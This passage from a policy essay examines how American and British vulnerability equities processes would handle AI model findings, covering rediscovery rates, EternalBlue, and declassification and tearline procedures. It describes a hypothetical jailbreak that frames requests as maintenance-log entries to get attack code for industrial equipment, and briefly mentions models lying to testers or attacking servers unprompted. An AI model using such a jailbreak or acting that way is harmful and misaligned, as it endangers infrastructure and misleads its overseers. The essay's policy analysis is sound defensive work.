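The same law requires an unclassified appendix stating how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those the vendors then patched. By early 2025 ODNI had released only one appendix, for fiscal 2023, although it should have produced them going back to 2018. Wyden published it as the Biden administration was ending.

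ODNI's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were flaws submitted for the first time, and 10 were flaws the board was reconsidering from an earlier year. The number patched "is unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. The charter requires the agency that disclosed a flaw to follow up with the vendor, so each agency should know which of its disclosures led to patches, but apparently nobody compiles the results.

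The more serious gap is the number of flaws the government kept secret. Officials used to say they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was still true in 2023, the board kept about three new flaws that year and disclosed 29. If it disclosed only half, it kept 29. The published figure fits either case, and it leaves out the exempt flaws.

A flaw that an agency exploits for four years before reporting it counts toward the 90% figure just like one it reports the next morning. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. A former White House official quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought it reasonable to assume that the agency had used many of these to gather intelligence before telling the companies. Late disclosure is common, since the ten reconsidered flaws in the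 2023 count, about a quarter of that year's total, had been kept secret for at least some time.

The stockpile may still be smaller than people imagine. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, had estimated from interviews, public documents and budgets that the NSA held only dozens of usable flaws. Healey had expected hundreds, as had most of the audience at the hacker conference Fortune covered. But he had only moderate confidence in the estimate, which is ten years old and predates AI models that can find such flaws in bulk. In 2025 he worried that the Trump administration, which had promised more hacking operations, could reverse the default and keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

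### The Windows flaw of January 2020

The best public example of the process working is a flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates. Computers use these certificates to confirm that a website or a piece of software comes from its claimed source. A certificate authority signs each one with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Windows checked that a public key matched one it trusted, but it did not properly check the mathematical settings that went with the key. An attacker could choose settings for which he knew a working private key, and then sign whatever he liked. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, wrote in *A Very Important Patch Tuesday* that the flaw let an attacker impersonate people, websites and software companies.

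The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 January 2020. Microsoft's *January 2020 Security Updates* (2020) presents the fix as a product of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the vendor time to prepare a patch before anyone publishes the details. The NSA later confirmed that it had put the flaw through the equities process. According to the security company Sophos, this was the first Windows flaw for which the agency took public credit. Sophos also noted that the flaw did not affect Windows' own update system, which meant that people could trust the patch.

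The NSA's decision to report the Windows certificate flaw to Microsoft was a good result, and a welcome change after the 2017 leak of EternalBlue, an attack tool built on a Windows flaw that the agency had kept to itself. But it is weak evidence about how the process normally works. It is unclear when the NSA first knew of the flaw or how long the review took (ASIS International, 2020). The agency might have reported it within two weeks or used it for years. The choice was also easier than most, because the American government runs Windows on many of its own computers and needs to be able to trust certificates too. Anne Neuberger, who led the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, was asked whether more reports would follow and said only that the agency would take each case "on its own merits", according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA*.

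### The British process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own equities process in November 2018. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend their networks. In its announcement, GCHQ (2018) openly says that it does not disclose every flaw it finds. Its test is much like the American one. GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if there is a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to *The Equities Process* by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), an independent watchdog for the intelligence services.

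A technical panel considers each flaw first, and harder cases can go up to an equity board and an oversight committee. NCSC staff take part at every stage, and officials review each decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. In Britain the NCSC's chief executive makes the final decision, whereas the American process gives the central administrative role to the NSA, according to SecurityWeek. The decision whether to tell a developer such as Microsoft about a flaw therefore rests with someone whose main job is to keep British computers safe.

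That person still works for GCHQ. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, praised the publication but objected that nearly all the people deciding came from the intelligence community. It wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* had an answer to part of this. He argued that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the spies would still look for flaws, and the defenders would be less likely to see them or have any say. The argument is fairly convincing, and CISA's trouble getting access to Mythos is an American example of the problem he described.

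Britain is more secretive in one respect. GCHQ has no public duty to report figures, so Britain has no equivalent of even the single page from ODNI. Each country also exempts from its own review any flaws that the other has shared with it. The country that found the flaw has presumably reviewed it already, but only against its own interests, so the interests of the partner's vendors and public get no separate review.

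### Taking the maintenance-log trick to the board

Suppose the tester who discovered the maintenance-log trick now wants to use the American process. Board members hold clearances, so her agency can submit the whole Secret report, including the thirty pages on the dam. This is an advantage because people who have read the whole report can judge how much of it the developer needs.

Her agency must first decide whether the trick is a vulnerability. The charter defines one as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, and it gives internal controls as an example of a component. A chatbot's filters seem to fit. But the definition excludes misusing a device's available features to make it do something non-standard, and typing a misleading story into a chat window arguably does that. An official who wanted to keep the trick from the board could reasonably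 argue that it isn't a vulnerability. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would have fit the definition much more clearly, because they let an attacker take over a computer.

It is also hard to tell whether a jailbreak is new. A conventional flaw usually sits in particular code, so two people can tell whether they have found the same one. If hobbyists already know that fake ship's logs can jailbreak the chatbot, the maintenance log might count as a new flaw or as a variant of the known one. A charter written for models could avoid both problems by covering any test result that the developer does not know about and could act on.

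If the agency submits the trick anyway and recommends telling the developer, the NSA circulates it the next day, and the other agencies have five business days to object. It isn't clear that any would. Developers often give government testers versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so an agency that wants attack code doesn't need a jailbreak. The trick would be more valuable if a foreign army had adopted the same chatbot, because American operators might use it to turn the chatbot against that army.

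An agency that uses the model itself has mixed motives. If its analysts rely on the commercial version, they might fear that a stricter filter will refuse their own legitimate work. They might also fear that an enemy could use the trick against them, and want it fixed quickly. The conflict is sharper when the finding is a dangerous capability. If the NSA has found that a model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of network, it may not want the developer to train that ability away, or even to learn which networks the agency tried. The NSA would then test the model, use it, run the secretariat for the equities process and sit on its board.

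The board's questions about patches are much easier to answer for a hosted chatbot. No users are left without the update, which removes one of the main arguments against disclosing ordinary flaws. The developer may also be able to search its logs for people who have already tried the trick, which the government cannot do alone. Moussouris's problem of counting the affected systems also largely disappears. The answers are the opposite for a model whose weights have been released. GCHQ's process excludes flaws in software that the vendor no longer supports, because nobody would issue a patch, and an official could apply similar reasoning to an old open-weight model.

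Relations with industry should also carry more weight than the charter's one-line question about them suggests. Microsoft cannot stop the NSA from studying Windows, but AI developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and a developer could stop doing so if it learned that the NSA had kept a jailbreak of its chatbot secret for a year.

### Who would speak for the people below the dam

No member of the board has public safety as its only job. Homeland Security comes closest, through CISA, and Commerce could speak for the developer's customers. Commerce also oversees CAISI, which probably knows more than anyone else on the civilian side about how to fix a model. (An October press release by the NSA (2026) names a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" at NIST, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.) But the charter predates CAISI and gives it no specific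 role, so Commerce's representative would have to bring it in.

Those who argue for disclosure also need to be able to check what they are told. CISA could not use Mythos in April, so if it had discussed a flaw in the model then, it would have had to rely on the NSA's account of how serious the flaw was.

Some government agencies with a stake in AI findings have no permanent seat in the equities process. The Interior Department, for example, runs many of the country's large dams. It could join a discussion by claiming a stake, but the secretariat alerts only existing members, so Interior might never learn of a finding that affects its dams. The health department would have the same problem with a jailbreak that helped people make a pathogen. When the original charter came out in 2016, civil liberties groups complained that only government agencies took part and nobody represented the public.

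If nobody objects, the deadlines after submission add up to 13 business days: one to notify, five to respond and seven to tell the developer. If someone objects, the experts get another seven business days and the case may wait for a monthly meeting, so the process could take two months before any appeal. OpenAI needed one business day to repair the ChatGPT Agent flaws. Even if everyone meets their deadlines, the equities process could use up the whole 30-day access period before a model's release.

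A vote to disclose would not by itself let the engineer read the report. The agency would still have to remove the secret parts or find someone at the developer with a clearance. Removing the secrets is often manageable for a Windows flaw, because the faulty code belongs to Microsoft and the agency can describe it without revealing what the agency was spying on. The same is true of the maintenance-log trick, but not of a long transcript of an AI agent attacking a classified network.

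### Findings that have no patch

The process is least suited to findings about dangerous capabilities. Suppose the tester's colleague discovers that, with the safeguards off, the chatbot can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a nerve agent. The model has simply answered a question well, so nobody has exploited a weakness. If the board took the case anyway, it might conclude that the vendor was unlikely to release an effective patch. Under the charter's questions, that would count against disclosure, even though the developer could still reduce the danger without a patch.

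The board's option to give out protective advice without describing the flaw is more useful here. NNSA did something similar with the list of indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier. But the board would have to treat this as a normal outcome for AI findings, whereas the charter offers it as an alternative to the usual choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret.

Unintended behaviour hardly fits the equities process. If a model lies to its testers or attacks a bystander's server without instructions, there may be no weakness for an outsider to exploit, and so nothing for the board to consider. Yet agencies would rarely have a reason to keep such a finding for their own use, so an alignment team might get this kind of report more easily than any other if somebody had the job of sending it.

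### Flaws found by AI, and proposals for change

The charter applies whether a person or a program found the flaw, so if an NSA analyst uses Mythos to discover one in a web server, it should go to the board like any other. But a board that meets monthly and argues over individual flaws cannot work at the scale of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and selected organisations use its models to find flaws in important software. Glasswing had disclosed 2,300 flaws in 392 open-source projects by about the start of September, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), while the government disclosed 39 in all of fiscal 2023. Faster disclosure may not lead to faster repair, since only 421 of the Glasswing flaws were known to have patches.

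In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that this coming wave of flaws requires the government to change how it decides which ones to keep for hacking. Daniel helped run the process in the White House and Healey has studied it for years, so their view deserves to be taken seriously. They are writing about flaws that AI finds in software, which are a different problem from flaws in the AI models themselves.

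The White House's June 2026 executive order does not mention the process or extend it to either kind. The order's clearinghouse coordinates patches. It started work in July under the name Gold Eagle, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The order does not specify whether an agency must hand over a flaw it would rather keep, or whether the equities board may consider the flaw first.

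The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December do not fit the old procedure well. *NSA says AI labs have discovered vulnerabilities in encryption tools* (McLaughlin and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA warned the public of a threat to the mathematics that protects the whole internet. The charter seems to apply, since it covers flaws however the government learns of them. But the board could not have decided alone to keep these weaknesses secret, because two companies already knew of them. No single vendor could patch them either, since a weakness in an algorithm affects everyone who uses it.

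The NSA's warning closely resembles the charter's option of giving out protective advice without disclosing the flaw. That could work in this case because people can switch to the newer post-quantum standards, which are unaffected, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). It is not clear whether the equities board was involved in the decision.

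## Weighing the risk of a leak against the risk of leaving the flaw open

An official who tells a developer about a finding risks a leak. If she says nothing, somebody else may discover the same flaw and use it. The equities charter includes questions about both dangers but gives no numbers for either. Even rough numbers help, because they differ greatly between a flaw in Windows and a jailbreak of a chatbot.

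### The case for keeping quiet

Some findings are dangerous even to write down. Suppose a chatbot gives a tester the right answer about a difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Chatbots also give many plausible wrong answers, so a terrorist who got the same reply would probably lack the expertise to tell that it was right. If the government wrote a report telling the developer to block that answer, the report would confirm that it is correct. A leak would therefore do great harm, while leaving the flaw unreported is fairly safe.

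The NSA has long reasoned this way about software. It calls a flaw "nobody but us", or NOBUS, if it believes only the United States can exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes "four acres of Cray computers" to use. Leaving such a flaw open puts Americans at little risk as long as the judgement is right. The maintenance-log trick would fail this test, because anyone with a computer and some patience could use it.

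A repair can also expose a source even if the report behind it never leaks. An agency might learn of a jailbreak by reading a foreign hacking group's messages. If the developer blocks the jailbreak a week after the group starts using it, the group may guess that somebody is reading its messages.

Two more arguments against an immediate warning apply in particular cases. If a model's weights are already public, a warning mostly increases the number of people who know about the flaw, and the lesson for the next model can often wait a few weeks. An agency may also want to exploit the flaw, for example against an enemy's army, and a fix would prevent that.

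Finally, the developer may not be able to keep the finding secret. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the AI companies' work on encryption. If foreign spies are already inside a developer's network, telling the developer about the flaw also tells the spies.

### The case for telling the developer

Secrecy doesn't fix the flaw. An attacker can still find the jailbreak without the government's report, and the developer, which could stop him, doesn't know the flaw exists.

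The two risks also last for different lengths of time. Once the developer has fixed a hosted model, the jailbreak is of very little use to a thief, so leaking it is dangerous mostly in the days before the repair. The danger of staying silent keeps growing until the developer is told. Most of the lasting damage from a leak would come from material the developer doesn't need, such as the thirty pages on the dam.

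Officials left to themselves probably withhold too much. An official who approves the release of a finding can be blamed if it leaks, because her signature is on the approval. If she withholds a flaw and an attacker uses it, years may pass before anyone connects the attack to her decision, and the file that would connect them is secret.

These arguments are strong for jailbreaks of hosted models and much weaker for weapons knowledge. For cases in between, a lot depends on how quickly other people find the same flaw.

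### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The best-known evidence is about ordinary software and predates AI models that could search for flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, drew on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A zero-day is a flaw for which the vendor has released no patch, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public.

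The researchers identified which of the flaws other people had since found and disclosed. They then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. After a year, outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half. No characteristic of a flaw predicted whether it would last, so an official can't tell from examining a flaw how long it will go undiscovered.

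Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, reached a higher estimate from a different kind of data. They collected reports of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted how many two separate parties had reported. The share was 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates had run from 1% to 9%. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

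That is the corrected version. Herr and colleagues' original paper, published three months earlier, put the rate for 2016 at 19.6%. It also suggested that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government was keeping secret and others had rediscovered. But Herr and colleagues had trusted the labels in Chrome's bug database, which counted some reports as duplicates when Google's automatic testing had generated them or the same person had filed twice. Checking by hand lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three points. The revised paper also drops a thought experiment about flaws held by intelligence agencies, presumably the source of the one-third figure.

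The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. People who report browser bugs are often chasing the same rewards in the same code, so they naturally find the same bugs. The RAND collection came from specialists who kept what they found, and their flaws may have been harder to spot. The RAND study also counts a rediscovery only if the flaw became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry about how often foreign spies find the same flaw and say nothing. The RAND figures would not include such discoveries, although the Lawfare article also says the figures might overstate the risk in one respect.

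There is a little evidence about the flaws the NSA itself holds. Herr and colleagues note that a 2017 leak of the agency's tools included five serious flaws, one of which somebody else had already found and used in attacks. They advise treating the resulting 20% rate sceptically, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stockpile leaked.

People in the trade disputed the long lifetimes. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average lifetime closer to one year, with a maximum of three. He knows the market, but a seller profits when customers believe their exploits will soon expire.

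The RAND collection is the closer match for a difficult flaw that an intelligence agency has found. It seems reasonable to treat 5.7% a year as a low estimate and 20% as a high one, at least for software flaws that people find without much help from AI.

### What Project Glasswing adds

Some newer evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which gave large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month.

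If one AI model can find so many more flaws, a second model can probably find many of the same ones. AI is best at finding memory errors, because these make a program crash, so the model can easily check its guesses. Two people searching the same code with similar models would presumably both start with memory errors.

The record of attacks looks more reassuring. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month. Afterwards the share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. So attackers were not using most of the extra flaws. But that may only be because they had worse tools. In a CAISI test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models, scored 21.4. Mosk also cites a UK AISI finding that the leading Chinese models perform about as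 well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. An agency that relies on being the only one able to find a flaw should perhaps expect that advantage to last only months.

The study also offers some evidence that telling developers more would not overwhelm them with reports. Vendors in Mosk's data took no longer to fix flaws than before, even with twice as many to fix. The Glasswing figures for open-source projects are less encouraging, as fewer than a fifth of the disclosed flaws were known to have patches. One likely explanation for the difference is that Apple and Microsoft have large security teams, while volunteers maintain many open-source projects. Another is that vendors usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so flaws still waiting for a patch may be missing from Mosk's data. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within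 a month of the launch, and had not yet disclosed most of them.

An AI developer with a hosted model is more like Microsoft than a volunteer, so it could probably handle a steady supply of government findings about its filters. Retraining a model is a much bigger job, and the study provides no evidence about how fast anyone can do it.

### A calculation for 90 days

Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor often gets 90 days to prepare a fix. If the chance of someone else finding the flaw is the same every day, and the chance over a year is *p*, then the chance over 90 days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(90/365). A yearly chance of 5.7% gives about 1.4% over 90 days, and 20% gives about 5.4%.

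Jailbreaks probably spread much faster. Anyone with an account can look for one, many different wordings may work, and people enjoy passing them on. With an assumed half-life of 30 days, somebody else finds half of all such jailbreaks within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. The chance that somebody else finds a given jailbreak within 90 days is then 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%.

The 30-day half-life is a guess. It may be far too short for something that took expert work, like the universal jailbreak that government testers built against Anthropic's filters. But a half-life of a year still gives about 16%, roughly three times the higher software figure.

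The assumption of a constant daily chance isn't quite right for software either. Lawfare puts the RAND risk for the first 90 days at less than 1%, a little below the formula's 1.4%. An average life of 6.9 years would imply a higher risk, about 3.5%, perhaps because a flaw's life can end in ways that the yearly discovery rate doesn't count. These differences are too small to matter much here.

Telling the developer about the flaw adds the chance of a leak. Suppose that chance is 2% and the developer needs seven days to fix the flaw. The total risk is then 2% plus the chance that the flaw doesn't leak but someone else finds it during those seven days.

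| Assumed rate of discovery by others | Risk if the agency stays silent for 90 days | Risk if it tells the developer | Leak chance at which the two risks are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 20% a year | 5.4% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Half-life of 30 days | 87.5% | 16.6% | 85% |

At the lowest rate, silence is slightly safer over 90 days. But a repair ends the risk permanently, while an agency that stays silent for a year faces the full 5.7% risk. For the jailbreak, silence becomes the better choice only if an official thinks a leak is at least about 85% likely. An official who believes that should probably worry about the developer's security in general.

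Delay is also risky. The shortest path through the equities process takes 13 business days, or about 18 calendar days. Under the 30-day assumption, somebody else has about a one in three chance of finding the jailbreak in that time.

The table shows the number of events, not how harmful they are. If someone leaks the maintenance-log trick three days before the fix, a few people may misuse the chatbot for three days, but nobody can take back a leaked correct detail of a bomb design. An official who thinks a leak would be fifty times as harmful as a rediscovery should give a 2% chance of a leak the same weight as a certain rediscovery. For weapons knowledge, this weighting could easily reverse the answer.

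The table also gives the silent agency a leak risk of zero, which is too generous.

### EternalBlue

The most famous flaw the NSA kept secret was in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. An attacker could take over a computer by sending it specially built messages, without a password or its owner clicking on anything. The NSA wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit the flaw. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency used the tool for more than five years, and that its officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. They kept it secret because the tool produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence.

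The chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within five years is about one in four at the 5.7% rate and about two in three at the 20% rate. But the secret got out through theft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing and offering for sale hacking tools it had taken from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools.

Once the NSA learned that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, it warned Microsoft, though the exact date isn't public. Microsoft took the unusual step of cancelling its February 2017 security update, and released a patch for the flaw on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

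Four weeks later, on 12 May, somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread itself from one computer to the next. It scrambled the files on each machine and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. Within days it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The attack slowed when a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had noticed in the code, and this turned out to work as an off switch. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. In June a second attack, NotPetya, used EternalBlue again and did even more damage.

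The late warning did help, because it gave Microsoft time to release a patch a month before the tool became public, and anyone who had installed the patch was safe from this method of infection. WannaCry spread because a great many people had still not installed it 59 days after its release. If the NSA had warned Microsoft five years earlier, or at the latest when the Shadow Brokers first appeared, many more computers would have had the patch by May 2017, but the agency would have lost a great deal of intelligence.

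Using a flaw can also expose it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group was using versions of related NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack.

A developer that hosts its model could avoid the wait for users to install a patch. With released weights, the outcome could be worse than WannaCry, because the old version would stay vulnerable however long people had to update. But EternalBlue is a single, spectacular case. The NSA may have kept many other flaws for years and used them successfully without a leak, and the public would not hear about those.

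Hayden had defended the agency through earlier scandals, but after the leak he said he could not defend it having such tools if it could not protect them.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

In 2026 the developers were the ones with a dangerous finding, and they had to decide whether to tell the government. In its joint statement with OpenAI of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explains that the encryption flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods they affect. The two companies discovered the flaws independently, reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

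It isn't clear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, this would be a striking case of rediscovery, since two AI developers would have found, within months of each other, weaknesses that human cryptographers had apparently missed for decades.

VandeHei says the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. At least three companies and two agencies knew this for months, and as far as anyone can tell, the methods still have not leaked. This is mildly encouraging for sharing secret findings with developers, though these companies were guarding their own discoveries and had strong reasons to be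 careful.

The public warning went less well. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to newer encryption, and eight technology companies backed the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that officials announced the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects these reactions. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites. Bitcoin's price plunged, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the news was.

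A partial warning tells attackers that there is something to find and roughly where to look, but doesn't tell defenders how much they need to do. That may be unavoidable for encryption, because millions of organisations have to act. Only one organisation has to fix a jailbreak of a hosted model, so the government can give that organisation the full details and wait until after the repair to tell everyone else.

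The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and confine anything further to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the account relied on unnamed sources. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but it is unclear whether all the companies complied. OpenAI may have had its own worries. According to The Information, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using AI on problems that could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

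The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency could truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI in general and still have asked for a pause on one subject.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against a pause. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves, but not slowing the discoveries down. People trust an encryption method because experts have spent decades trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

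Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and her argument suits Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite it in their statement and want to continue the research. The argument is still good if the main danger is that China makes the same discovery independently, because a pause would then set defenders back without any benefit. But the officials feared theft, and thieves would find less to steal from a company that has stopped working on the problem. Replacing the world's encryption also takes years, so a few months' delay is more useful than it would be for a flaw that a developer could fix in a day.

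The same disagreement applies to findings about AI models. If an agency thinks hackers will find a jailbreak on their own, it should tell the developer right away. If it thinks they could realistically get the jailbreak only by stealing it from the developer, the agency has a reason to wait, or at least to ask who at the developer will see the report.

### When to tell rival developers

A trick that works on one company's chatbot may well work on another's. CAISI has agreements with five developers, so government testers could try the maintenance log on each company's models within days. The developer whose model they tested first should hear about the flaw at once, since waiting for the other results would only leave its model exposed for longer. The others should ideally hear before the first company's fix goes live.

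Fixing the flaw reveals it. People who have been using maintenance logs to get attack code will notice when the chatbot starts refusing, and some will try the same method on competing chatbots.

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of leaking the trick, the combined chance is about 9.6%. But under the 30-day assumption, if the other four have to wait even a week, there is a 15% chance that somebody else finds the trick in that time. Telling all five therefore seems right for a jailbreak that spreads quickly, but not for an obscure flaw with a 5.7% yearly chance of discovery, unless the testers have confirmed that the other models share it.

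The first developer may reasonably object, because it gave the government access to an unreleased model and a report on how its filters failed would help its competitors. The testers can address most of this concern by giving each company the trick and only the results for its own model. It is harder to make private warnings fair, since they give recipients a commercial advantage and the government would be choosing who gets them. Companies without an agreement would probably get no warning, especially while CAISI's public reports are on hold.

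Mosk describes Chinese rules that require vendors to report flaws in their network products to a government ministry within two days. It is unclear whether a jailbreak would count, but an American agency would have to assume that anything it told DeepSeek could reach the Chinese government within days. If the model's weights are public, the developer could not repair the existing copies anyway. American companies that run the model could add their own filters, so the agency would probably do more good by warning them instead.

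## Writing a version of the finding that can be shared

Once an agency has decided to tell the developer, someone has to write a version of the finding that an engineer without a clearance may read. This could be very easy for the maintenance-log trick. The White House's 2009 order on classification requires agencies to mark which portions of a secret document are classified and which are not. If the tester marked her two paragraphs about the trick as unclassified, an official can send the developer a copy of them after the agency's usual release checks.

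She may well have marked them Secret, though, because they mention the dam or simply because everything around them was secret. The agency then has to change their classification or write a new version that leaves the secret out.

### Declassifying the two paragraphs

Officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the order's standards for secrecy. The tester usually can't do this herself, because she only carried over someone else's decision to classify. The official who made the original decision can do it, as can that person's successor or supervisor, or anyone the agency has authorized in writing. If she worked from an old classification guide for dam control systems, the right official may work in another department and not know what a jailbreak is. The order sets no deadline for an answer.

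An agency head, or the senior official responsible for classification, can also release information that still qualifies as secret if the public interest outweighs the likely damage. The order allows this only in exceptional cases. A jailbreak that criminals were already using against water systems might qualify, but removing the reference to the dam from the finding would usually be quicker.

The tester can also argue that her paragraphs should never have been secret. The order encourages people with access to challenge markings they think are wrong, forbids retaliation against them, and lets them appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. Appeals are slow. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), which confirms that the 2009 order still governs classification, puts the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of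 them there because an agency missed a deadline. Under procedures that ISOO issued in August, the panel will look for cases where a single ruling can settle many appeals. Its rulings bind the whole government, and agencies must write them into their classification guides. A ruling that a jailbreak's wording is not secret in itself would come too late for this chatbot but could save a lot of time with later ones.

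The developer has less power to force a decision. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard for a company that doesn't know the report exists. Companies can't make these requests to intelligence agencies such as the NSA, though an employee who is a US citizen or permanent resident could make one in their own name.

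Declassification preserves the most detail, because the developer gets the complete released passage, but it is hard to reverse. After a public release, information can be reclassified only if the agency head approves in writing and the agency can recover the information without drawing attention to it.

### Downgrading, and a possible shortcut for British findings

Downgrading moves information to a lower level of secrecy, for example from Top Secret to Secret. The same officials decide, again without a deadline, and they may first have to remove whatever justified the higher level. An engineer without a clearance still can't read the result, because even Confidential material requires one. Downgrading helps only if the company has staff whose clearances cover the new level but not the original one.

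An American agency must protect a secret British finding at least as strictly as Britain does, so it probably could not lower the classification without asking Britain. But the order permits lighter handling for foreign information that needs less protection than American Confidential material, and people with a need to know may then read it without a clearance or a signed nondisclosure agreement. The engineer could perhaps read a British finding handled this way even though he could not read an American one classified as Confidential, the lowest level.

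### Tearlines

Intelligence agencies have a faster procedure, which ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* set out in 2012. A tearline gives the substance of a secret report without its sources, methods or operational details, at a lower classification where possible. The engineer could start work on the maintenance-log trick from a one-sentence tearline such as "Users can get the chatbot to write attack code for industrial equipment by presenting each request as an entry in a maintenance log."

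An agency that wants a tearline asks the agency that wrote the report and may suggest wording. The originating agency should generally answer within seven calendar days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or critical infrastructure. It must explain any refusal. The requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency, and if the agencies still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

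Seven days is quick for declassification, but the directive binds only intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. CAISI is not one, so it would need an intelligence agency to make the request for it. The directive covers intelligence reports, and a test of an American company's chatbot is not clearly one. The directive more clearly applies if the NSA intercepts messages in which a foreign group describes the trick. Agencies that circulate raw threat information identifying a method of attack must include an unclassified tearline.

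Agencies may leave out a lot, including anything that identifies a source, restricted information from foreign governments, and all "sensitive compartmented information", a category that covers much of the most closely held intelligence. The version they share must still agree with the original report. An agency can therefore shorten its account of how a model misbehaved, but it shouldn't mislead the developer about what happened.

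### What the CUI label adds

An agency can use the controlled unclassified information (CUI) label to limit who sees a tearline or a set of declassified prompts, but not to lower a finding's classification. The agency applies the label itself, so labeling could take hours rather than weeks if an existing category covers the material.

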